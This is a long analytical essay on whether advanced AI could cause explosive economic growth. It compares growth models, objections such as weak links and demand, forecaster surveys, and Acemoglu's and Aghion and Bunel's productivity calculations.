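*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how fast an economy run entirely by robots could reproduce itself with today's production methods. If its factories ran almost around the clock, the economy would double every six to ten months. The post treats this as the speed an economy could reach if people optimised it for growth. That is an upper limit, since real economies also build houses and run hospitals.

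### The feedback from ideas

A is constant in these calculations, but it rises as technology improves. With 20% of output invested, doubling A once raises growth from 3% to 11% a year, and doubling it again raises growth to 27%. How soon A doubles depends on research.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard description of research, in which more effort produces more ideas, but each advance makes the next one harder to find:

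growth of A = constant × A^(−φ) × (research effort)^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies technology, A, by 2^(λ/φ). The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling effort eventually raises technology by about 25%.

If AI does the research, a country can double its researchers by building more machines. Suppose it doubles all its capital, including the machines that do research. Output doubles because there are twice as many machines, and rises by another 25% because technology improves, so it ends up 2.5 times as large. The country can spend the extra output on more machines, so the next doubling comes sooner.

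Growth is called hyperbolic when the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that doubles in 20 years then doubles again in 10, then in 5, and the model's output becomes infinite within 40 years. Infinite output is impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out must eventually slow growth, and economists disagree about how soon.

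Growth becomes hyperbolic whenever capital's exponent plus λ/φ exceeds 1. Today the sum is about 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, which is consistent with steady growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would become hyperbolic once capital's exponent passed 0.68, so machines would not have to replace every worker.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses the same feedback to explain why growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. In models driven by ideas, a larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback stopped around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since firms can use extra output to add AI researchers without waiting for births. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI, according to Erdil and Besiroglu.

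In the Asterisk debate, the sceptical side warned that a model's simplifications may be harmless in its usual setting but misleading outside it. Besiroglu answered that growth had accelerated before, after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. Both points are fair. Growth rates can change by a large factor, as they did then, but those accelerations took centuries and started from growth close to zero.

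More than one kind of model produces this result. Trammell and Korinek surveyed many growth models that include AI, among them models where machines replace workers fully, partly or task by task. Some predict a moderate acceleration and others growth without bound. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that in 2001 the economist Robin Hanson estimated that growth would rise from 4.3% a year to about 40% once machines did most jobs.

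### How quickly the whole economy could automate

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but they expect the effects on GDP to arrive with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman's account of monetary policy. They also argue that AI differs from a sudden influx of a million new workers.

The effect of automation on growth rates depends heavily on the length of the diffusion lag. Suppose that automating everything would eventually make the economy ten times larger than it would otherwise be. If that takes 10 years, it adds about 26% a year to growth. Over 30 years it adds 8%, and over 50 years 4.7%. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning to support forecasts of explosive growth, arguing that automation squeezed into a short period would produce a large surge in output, though perhaps a temporary one.

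In the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic, growth depends heavily on adoption as well as ability. In the substantial scenario, AI can perform half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies don't use it for every task it could do. The extreme scenario, with growth of 15%, requires AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, near-complete automation of knowledge work and rapid adoption across occupations, according to Financial Express. Even then, people still do the physical work.

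Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people may keep for decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Automating these jobs would require robots, trust or both, which cheaper computing alone will not provide.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who defend the case for explosive growth, call regulation one of the stronger objections to it, but they think regulation could prevent explosive growth only with lasting cooperation between countries. Otherwise, the countries that allowed AI would pull ahead, and the falling cost of training would make the rules harder to enforce. This is a good answer to the idea of a ban but a weaker one to slow adoption, because each hospital, school board and building inspector can take years to change without consulting the others.

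Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate that growth would be only slightly lower if investment took a few years to produce working AI systems. But their calculation leaves out the time employers would need to reorganise around those systems, which is the delay that most economists cite.

### Whether people would spend more on what machines make

Because GDP weights goods by what people spend on them, its growth depends on how much of their spending goes to automated goods. If the output of those goods grows 50% a year and everything else grows 1%, total growth is:

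| Share of spending on automated goods | Total growth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 2.5% |

As a good becomes cheap and plentiful, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Productive sectors then shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly, such as health care and child care, take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Jones gave the example of computers in slides for the Hoover Institution (2025). Computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so fast that information technology still accounts for only a few percent of GDP.

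Some spending may still go to human workers even after machines can do the work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, observes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earned about $17.47 an hour plus tips, against an average wage of $2 to $3 in India, because richer customers pay for human service. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Imas and Trammell discussed a future in which people sell such services to one another alongside an economy made up only of machines. The interviewer asked whether the human part would keep shrinking as a share of the total.

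A preference for human services, such as human baristas, slows measured growth only if people devote most of their spending to them. If they spend a fixed tenth of their income on human company and the rest on things that machines make, growth stays high. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who cite this preference as an objection to explosive growth have not taken seriously an AI that can do almost anything a person can. Nobody knows how people a hundred times richer than people today would divide their spending, but past experience with food, clothing and electronics favours the sceptics of explosive growth.

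Trammell argues that even if GDP grew slowly for this reason, prosperity could still grow explosively once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves. GDP could also grow explosively while prosperity grows slowly.

### Whether there would be enough buyers and investment

Another objection is that a fully automated economy still needs customers, and most people live on wages. This is a serious problem in Korinek and Suh's model, where full automation raises growth to 18% a year but cuts wages by about 85%, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a longer version of Cunningham's collection.

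In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas argues that if most people can't afford the output, and the few who can already have all they want, firms will cut production and investment. Actual output then falls even though automation has raised potential output. Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces saving, so the country runs down its capital and output falls.

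The obvious reply is that the owners of the machines could buy more machines. Spending on new factories and data centres counts towards GDP just as spending on food does. Erdil and Besiroglu add that automation might raise saving, because it would make investment more productive and shift income towards people who save a lot. In the growth formula above, a higher saving rate means faster growth.

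The Foundation for American Innovation's essay argues that this is unlikely to last. If owners spent all their income on more capital, production would run far ahead of consumption, profits would collapse, and the country would be left with unused capital, like China's empty apartment blocks. But the essay also treats a general shortage of demand as a short-run problem that governments and central banks can correct, which seems right. Weak demand could delay a boom or cut it short, and how long demand stayed weak would depend heavily on taxes and transfers. The objection doesn't show that growth would stay slow for decades.

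Economists who expect explosive growth have a harder time explaining why investors spend so little on AI today. Potlogea and Ho report that in their GATE model, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output. That is fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners pledged to spend on data centres over several years. The result barely changed when they assumed that AI developers could capture only part of the benefits of their research. When they also assumed that investors doubted how far automation could go, the optimal investment fell only to about 15% of world output.

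They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may have noticed something the model omits. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. *GATE* (2025), the model's technical paper, describes a system that connects computing power, algorithms and automation to investment. If the model overstates how easily these turn into output, its growth rates and recommended spending will both be too high.

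### Whether ideas would keep coming

Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep incomes growing at a constant rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay argues that this weakens the case for explosive growth, because if ideas are getting harder to find, additional researchers will produce less and less, whether they are people or machines.

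However, Erdil and Besiroglu already account for that finding, since their 0.32 figure comes from the same work by Bloom and colleagues. If research effort doubles every 13 years and each doubling raises technology by 25%, technology grows by about 1.7% a year. If AI made it possible to double research effort every year, technology would grow by about 25% a year on the same relationship. Ideas would get harder to find much faster, but research effort would grow fast enough to outweigh this.

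The essay's better argument is that the 0.32 will not stay fixed. The figure measures what happened when a country gradually added human researchers, and the essay argues that it will fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. The essay also questions whether ideas spread as freely as the models assume, since a better way to make pizza does little to improve hamburgers. Nobody can test these claims until AI makes research effort grow that rapidly.

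Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI laboratories run short of it before they run short of people, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The article quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the computing power would make work on the company's Gemini models perhaps five times faster. On that estimate, more computing power would still help a great deal, and the limit is how quickly firms can build chips and power plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that chip supply should not stop an industrial explosion for long, because chips need only a modest share of the capital in a robot economy and firms can expand the industry that makes them.

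In his Hoover slides, Jones treats research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. As machines take over more of them, scientists concentrate on the rest, and the pace of discovery comes to depend on the number of scientists and on how quickly automation frees more of their time, so progress speeds up without exploding. Jones and Tonetti group a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones with this view. They list another 2025 paper, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek, on whether automating AI research would be enough to produce explosive growth, among those that raise that possibility.

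Even if the sceptics are right that technology will not accelerate at all, the formula growth = s × A − d still applies if machines can replace workers, and cheap enough AI workers would make growth very fast. Moll and Imas's claim that all five of their conditions must hold is therefore too strong. Growth that keeps accelerating requires explosive technology growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 AI worker produces 30% growth without it.

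### How much one slow task can hold back the rest

The calculations that predict explosive growth assume that machines can make up for whatever is scarce. If land and other inputs that nobody can make earned 10% of income, capital's exponent would be 0.9, and growth would still accelerate because 0.9 + 0.32 is well above 1. But this calculation holds land's share fixed at 10%, and landowners might collect a growing share of income if land became much scarcer relative to everything else.

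Weak links, or bottlenecks, are tasks that limit total output no matter how productive the other tasks become. Economists also speak of the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, on the blog Conversable Economist, illustrates the idea with a car in which only some parts could survive 300 miles an hour. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay in that journal, Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

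The strength of weak links depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero it cannot do so at all, as when ten car bodies and one engine make one car. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even when some tasks become free and unlimited. Jones and Tonetti derive how much GDP would then rise:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

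The share is the part of GDP that those tasks account for today. It is about 2% for software and perhaps a third for thinking work that people could do remotely, on the rough assumption that half of all pay goes to such work. The last row of the table shows the case where machines take over tasks worth 95% of GDP.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
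| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 89 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive AI in every office job would raise GDP by only 19%, or less than two percentage points a year if it took ten years. At 0.75, the same change over the same decade would add about 13% a year. Few numbers in the debate matter more than this elasticity, but economists know it poorly. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it measures substitution between capital and labour, which is related to substitution between tasks but not the same.

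The 19% figure also assumes that the output of all other tasks stays constant, so the people who used to do office work do nothing instead. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by nearly 80%. The true figure should lie somewhere between, because retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time. In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and their colleagues, the gain by 2030 is 32%.

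### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much automation had contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far each had been automated over time. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

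Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, but if automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure would fall to 0.1. They use the historical estimates to simulate the future in two ways:

| | Automation continues as before | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
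|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement relative to people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

These simulations include automated research. More automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this loop in one number, roughly

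(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

where the automation rate is the speed at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks. If the result is above 1, growth explodes. The historical automation rate of 1.7% a year puts it just under 1, and the computer industry's 4% puts it at about 2. The break-even rate is 1.75%, so Jones and Tonetti's "business as usual" economy falls barely short of an explosion. In the very long run it grows by 19% a year, but weak links make the journey so slow that few people alive today would notice much of it.

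That long-run figure is also sensitive to population growth. It assumes that the population grows by 1% a year, and at 0.5% the figure would be 9.5%. The faster simulation starts from growth of 4.2% per person in 2020, about twice what the United States has achieved since, so the economy would have to catch up with the simulation before an explosion could happen by 2060.

The simulations also vary whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If people must always do some of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. When the model is calibrated to historical data, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so observing it over the coming decades would not show which outcome to expect.

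GATE produces much faster growth, although it also includes weak links. Potlogea and Ho report growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and above 30% once it can do 50 to 70%. They then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

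GATE's default setting implies a σ of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti chose. Potlogea and Ho say that stricter settings usually fail to prevent a large acceleration, so σ cannot be the whole explanation. GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it, and it omits robots and slow adoption. Critics who think GATE understates growth object that it leaves out TFP growth and the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software.

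Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model from the AI optimists' side. Coey discusses an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, and argues that little in the model is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve every task at once, but in practice firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This objection is strong because the scarcer a task becomes, the more profitable it is to automate. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment and who could relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Because Jones and Tonetti take their numbers from the past several decades, the model also cannot reflect what the last few years of AI progress may have changed.

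Coey admits that proposing such extensions is far easier than building a model with them. Some of the changes might also matter less than they seem to. Digital workers could not teach a kindergarten class or do a rewiring job, so such tasks would remain weak links until robots could do them.

The remaining disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the tasks people still do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than he does. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that the post discusses, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, compared with 9.6% in the March 2026 version. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still do about a fifth of tasks. If AI took over half of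 those in the next ten years, the automation rate would be about 7% a year, which is four times its historical average and well above the 4% at which the faster simulation begins.

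## Whether the two sides disagree about AI or about the economy

One person may forecast 2.5% growth and another 25% because they expect different things of AI, or because they expect the same AI but disagree about what it would do to the economy. Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested his claim on their survey and came to the opposite conclusion. The two sides' forecasts should converge as everyone sees what AI can do if Cunningham is right, but could stay far apart for years even as AI improves if Karger and colleagues are right.

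### Evidence for each view

The lowest forecast in Cunningham's collection and one of the highest fit his view well. Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with about 20% of tasks, that employers will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost. Labour makes up a little under 60% of all costs, so the gain in TFP over the whole decade is:

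0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Korinek and Suh also build up the economy's output from individual tasks, but assume that AI takes over all of them within 20 years and get growth of 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists three questions that separate the published forecasts, and the first is which jobs AI can automate. A single team can produce much of the range by varying its assumptions. The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic differ in what AI can do and how widely employers use it, and they give growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, as Leam (2026) notes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*.

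However, Acemoglu's inputs partly describe the economy. The 23%, for example, depends on what it costs to install and run a system compared with the wages it saves. His formula would also give modest growth for a much more capable AI. If employers could profitably automate every task at the same 27% saving, TFP would rise by about 15% over ten years, or 1.4 points a year. To get explosive growth from the formula, he would have to assume that tasks also become far cheaper.

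Other economists accept the technological premise but still forecast modest growth. Charles Jones expects AI to keep improving very fast and thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects only a modest effect on growth for the next decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics takes a similar view in an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one and will speed up growth, though not to the rates that many people in Silicon Valley predict. He gives the example of cancer research, where AI could invent any number of compounds but each would still need years of clinical trials. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past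 each other*, Coey traces most of the divide to the belief that weak links like these limit growth.

### Dividing up the spread of forecasts

Karger and colleagues quantified each kind of disagreement by dividing the variance of the growth forecasts, a standard measure of spread, among four sources. A forecaster can be unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario and which scenario will occur. Forecasters can also disagree with one another about either of these questions.

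They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both also allow for some error around each growth figure, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 points otherwise. Pooled together, A and B give rapid progress a 25% chance. Their pooled growth forecast is 7.6% if progress is rapid, close to A's figure because A supplies most of the probability, and 2.24% if it is not. The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur is:

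0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.4

The total variance is about 6.0, and 89% of it comes from uncertainty about which scenario will occur. Of those 89 percentage points, 11 come from A and B's disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is, and the rest from each one's own uncertainty. Their disagreement about growth within each scenario adds only 3 points. A and B therefore disagree mainly about AI, as Cunningham's view would predict.

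The survey's real forecasts divide up very differently:

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | A and B | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will come | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
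| Disagreement about which scenario will come | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread in economists' 2030 growth forecasts as disagreement about which scenario will occur. This is the main evidence against Cunningham's view. Karger and colleagues also compared economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-average chance with those who gave it a lower one. The first group forecast only slightly higher growth, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

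Most of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. The shares in the table imply that this uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, while economists' central forecasts differ from one another by about 0.6 points.

### How far the result reaches

The method counts a disagreement about AI only to the extent that it changes the growth forecast. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the published shares imply that they expected growth to be only about one point higher under rapid progress, so this disagreement hardly affected their growth forecasts. If they had all expected rapid progress to add ten points instead, the same differences in probability would have contributed about a hundred times as much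 variance, roughly twice as much as their disagreement about growth within the scenarios.

The 0.3% is so small because economists think the pace of AI progress makes little difference to growth by 2030. That is a belief about the economy, so it supports Karger and colleagues. It also means the same method might support Cunningham if he applied it to people who all expected capable AI to cause a boom.

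The researchers' simplifications matter less. They asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. The method therefore counts disagreement about whether AI progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about growth. Economists' median forecasts for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, and a rough calculation suggests that merging them explains one or two of the 16 percentage points. The researchers also dropped economists whose answers were inconsistent, between 11% and 21% depending on the question. Answers that combined a high chance of rapid progress with a narrow overall range were the most likely to fail this check, so it may have removed some of the people whose views of AI mattered most to their forecasts.

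A harder problem is that respondents may have understood the "rapid" scenario differently. It combines research, writing, software and household robots, and of two people who accept it, one may picture AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that goes far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. They think the effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the description in their written answers mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

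Written answers may not reveal the whole difference between the two sides. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across the board.) When he did ask, he decided that this might happen and that things would "go bananas" if it did. Survey respondents could likewise accept a scenario in words but forecast growth for a milder one. One person's account is weak evidence about the 69 economists in the survey, but it suggests an experiment in which some respondents describe an ordinary day in the rapid scenario before they forecast its growth.

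The survey also provides little evidence about the people Cunningham had most in mind. *AI's phony war?* concludes from the survey that the divide mostly vanishes once both sides have to make forecasts, "except where it matters most". That is fair for the people who answered, and Karger and colleagues likewise find more disagreement within the groups than between them. But the sample may lack the insiders with the most extreme expectations, and Karger and colleagues suggest that those insiders may also expect AI to go well beyond the rapid scenario.

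Both diagnoses can be right about different pairs of people. In the 2023 debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu and his sceptical opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, agreed to discuss only AI able to do most or all of the tasks that people do. Once such AI exists, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth lasting at least a decade at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. They were still far apart after largely setting aside the question of AI's capabilities, so Karger and colleagues' diagnosis fits them.

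By contrast, Besiroglu and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagree mostly about AI, so Cunningham's diagnosis fits them better. Besiroglu thought that AI matching people in generality and ability was about 80% likely to arrive this century. The superforecasters gave such AI a 13% chance by 2070, and a year of more than 15% growth a 3.8% chance by then. If that growth requires such AI, their forecasts imply that it was about 29% likely once the AI arrived. Besiroglu's probability for the AI is therefore about six times theirs, while his probability for the growth that would follow is only about twice theirs. The comparison is loose, because the dates and the definitions of growth differ.

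### Attempts to produce agreement

A simpler explanation for the whole dispute would be that the two sides misunderstand each other, and the Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people a good chance to clear that up. Its 2022 tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers asked them to explain their forecasts, showed each group the other's arguments, and offered rewards for predicting what the other group would say, which is impossible to do well without understanding its reasons. The median superforecaster's probability of growth above 15% in some year before 2100 fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the AI experts stayed at 25%, so the gap widened from fivefold to tenfold.

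The participants had dozens of questions to answer and may have given this one too little time. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran what it called an adversarial collaboration with 22 people, half of them sceptical about the dangers of AI and half concerned. Each spent between 20 and 80 hours on it over two months. They had to keep revising a summary of their opponents' main arguments until the opponents accepted it as accurate. The Institute reported that the concerned participants put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. The two groups' forecasts did not converge. *Risk Analysis* later published the results as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

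The collaboration was about catastrophe rather than growth, so it bears on this dispute only by analogy. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, which made them less likely to reach agreement than two typical economists. But the participants could state the opposing case to its supporters' satisfaction and still rejected it, so their disagreement did not come from a failure to listen.

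### Weak arguments and different starting beliefs

In August 2026 Asterisk published an essay that tries to explain this record. It has no byline, but the writer describes himself as a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate, so he must be Clancy. He thinks the two sides fail to persuade each other because their arguments are weak. People start with some belief about how likely explosive growth is and should change it only as much as the evidence warrants. He considers growth models poor evidence, citing Jones and Tonetti, whose simulations produce either an explosion or business as usual depending on the assumptions. In his view, people's final beliefs come mostly from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI.

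He concedes that this is partly a tautology, since an argument that changes nobody's mind is weak by definition, but some arithmetic shows it is more than that. Suppose a new argument ought to double anyone's odds of explosive growth. A superforecaster at 2.5% should move to about 5%, and an AI expert at 25% should move to 40%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 22.5 to about 35 percentage points. To bring the superforecaster up to 25%, an argument would have to multiply the odds by 13, and nothing in the growth literature is that decisive.

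Different starting beliefs can't explain everything that happened in the tournament. The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, which roughly halved their odds. If the AI experts had started elsewhere but weighed the same arguments in the same way, their odds would also have halved and their median would have dropped from 25% to about 14%, but it didn't move. Individual experts may have changed their forecasts a good deal without changing the median, but the more likely explanation is that the two groups also disagreed about how strong the arguments were. Clancy's account can be stretched to cover this, because a lifetime's experience also affects which arguments a person finds plausible.

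In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. For example, crops take time to grow, audiences pay to see live musicians, and plumbers need licences. He says none of these would prevent explosive growth alone, but together they might. Besiroglu replies that engineers could launch a hundred rockets at once instead of testing one a year, that simulations could replace many experiments, and that the profits at stake would push governments to relax their rules. Clancy calls much of this speculative. It is, but so is his own confidence that the bottlenecks together would be enough to prevent explosive growth, and neither of them had data that could settle the question.

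Clancy and Besiroglu also interpret the steady growth of the twentieth century differently. Machines took over one task after another during that time, so Clancy thinks the steady growth is a sign that models predicting an explosion leave something out. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines did small parts of a job and required costly changes around them, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. A century of data about other technologies is not enough to show who is right, and people may well decide based on their first impression of AI instead.

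At the end of the debate, Clancy says he distrusts economic models because he doubts that pure reasoning can reveal much about situations nobody has experienced. He then suggests that the limits of reasoning may also limit AI, since an AI's main advantage would be more reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning achieves a great deal will tend to trust the models and also expect more from AI. Because this belief concerns both AI and the economy, it has no obvious place in either Cunningham's diagnosis or Karger and colleagues'.

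Honest people can therefore disagree for a long time. An insider who stays at 25% after hearing the other side out, or an economist who stays at 2.5%, may have considered the arguments in good faith or may have made up their mind beforehand, and the unchanged forecast doesn't show which.

Weak evidence is a better reason to keep an initial estimate than to be very confident in it. Potlogea and Ho find it hard to justify high confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain. At the end of the 2023 debate, Besiroglu suggested that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable, given AI that can do what people do. That range excludes Clancy's 10 to 20%, though there seems to be no good reason to exclude it. A century of steady growth is a sound reason to start with a low probability, but it is a weaker one for a world in which machines can do all the work, because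 nobody has data from such a world. Clancy proposed that they meet again when GDP per head had tripled to see who had been right. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

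## What counts as dismissing a forecast

Dismissing a forecast means rejecting it without engaging its premises, whereas rejecting it for stated reasons, even bad ones, is disagreement. Readers can tell which an economist has done only from the economist's reasons, because someone could forecast 2.5% growth after thinking hard about machines that can do all human work, or without ever taking the idea seriously.

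Economists who do not expect explosive growth respond to the forecast in four main ways:

| Response | What someone might say | Is it dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that such AI will come | "Machines won't be able to do most jobs this century" | Only if the speaker gives no reason |
| Denying that it would bring explosive growth | "Even very capable AI would add a point or two" | Only if the speaker gives no reason |
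| Declining to say | "I don't know how to model that" | No |
| Ridiculing the question | "That's science fiction" | Yes |

An economist dismisses a forecast of explosive growth by rejecting it for a reason that doesn't concern the forecast itself. For example, "People always say this about new machines" is a remark about people, and it would be true whether or not AI could do every job. "Hospitals take 20 years to change how they work" is a reason to doubt the forecast, because it is a claim about the economy that could be false, and explosive growth partly depends on whether it is true. Asking what would change the economist's mind helps to tell the two kinds of reason apart. Someone who expects robots to stay clumsy would have to reconsider if robots became skilful.

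AI researchers can be dismissive too. For example, saying that economists lack imagination gives no reason to expect 30% growth. Since a single article can contain both mockery and careful argument, it makes more sense to judge statements than people.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Critics of the profession often point to *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which tests the claim that AI will have large effects on the whole economy. Acemoglu circulated a draft in 2024, and the journal *Economic Policy* published the paper a year later.

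Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about productivity. If a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the share of output that those tasks account for, multiplied by the average saving on them. With the inputs that the MIT Stone Center lists for the paper, the sum is:

share of output in affected tasks = 20% × 23% ≈ 4.6%

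average saving on those tasks = 27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%

rise in TFP = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

His draft used the same 20%, 23% and 27%, but it put the last input, labour's share of the value of the work, at 57%, which is why some accounts give a total of 0.71%.

The gain comes to less than 0.07% a year. By June 2026 Acemoglu was giving a lower figure, about 0.55% for the decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He argues that most studies of AI at work cover easy, well-defined tasks, so they exaggerate how much AI would save on other tasks.

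None of this is dismissal. Acemoglu puts a number on each step, and anyone who thinks a number is wrong can replace it.

### How the same formula gives ten times as much

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel start from Acemoglu's draft. They keep its formula and its 57% for labour, but replace the other inputs because they read the evidence on them differently.

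| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

None of the differences is huge, but multiplying them produces a tenfold gap.

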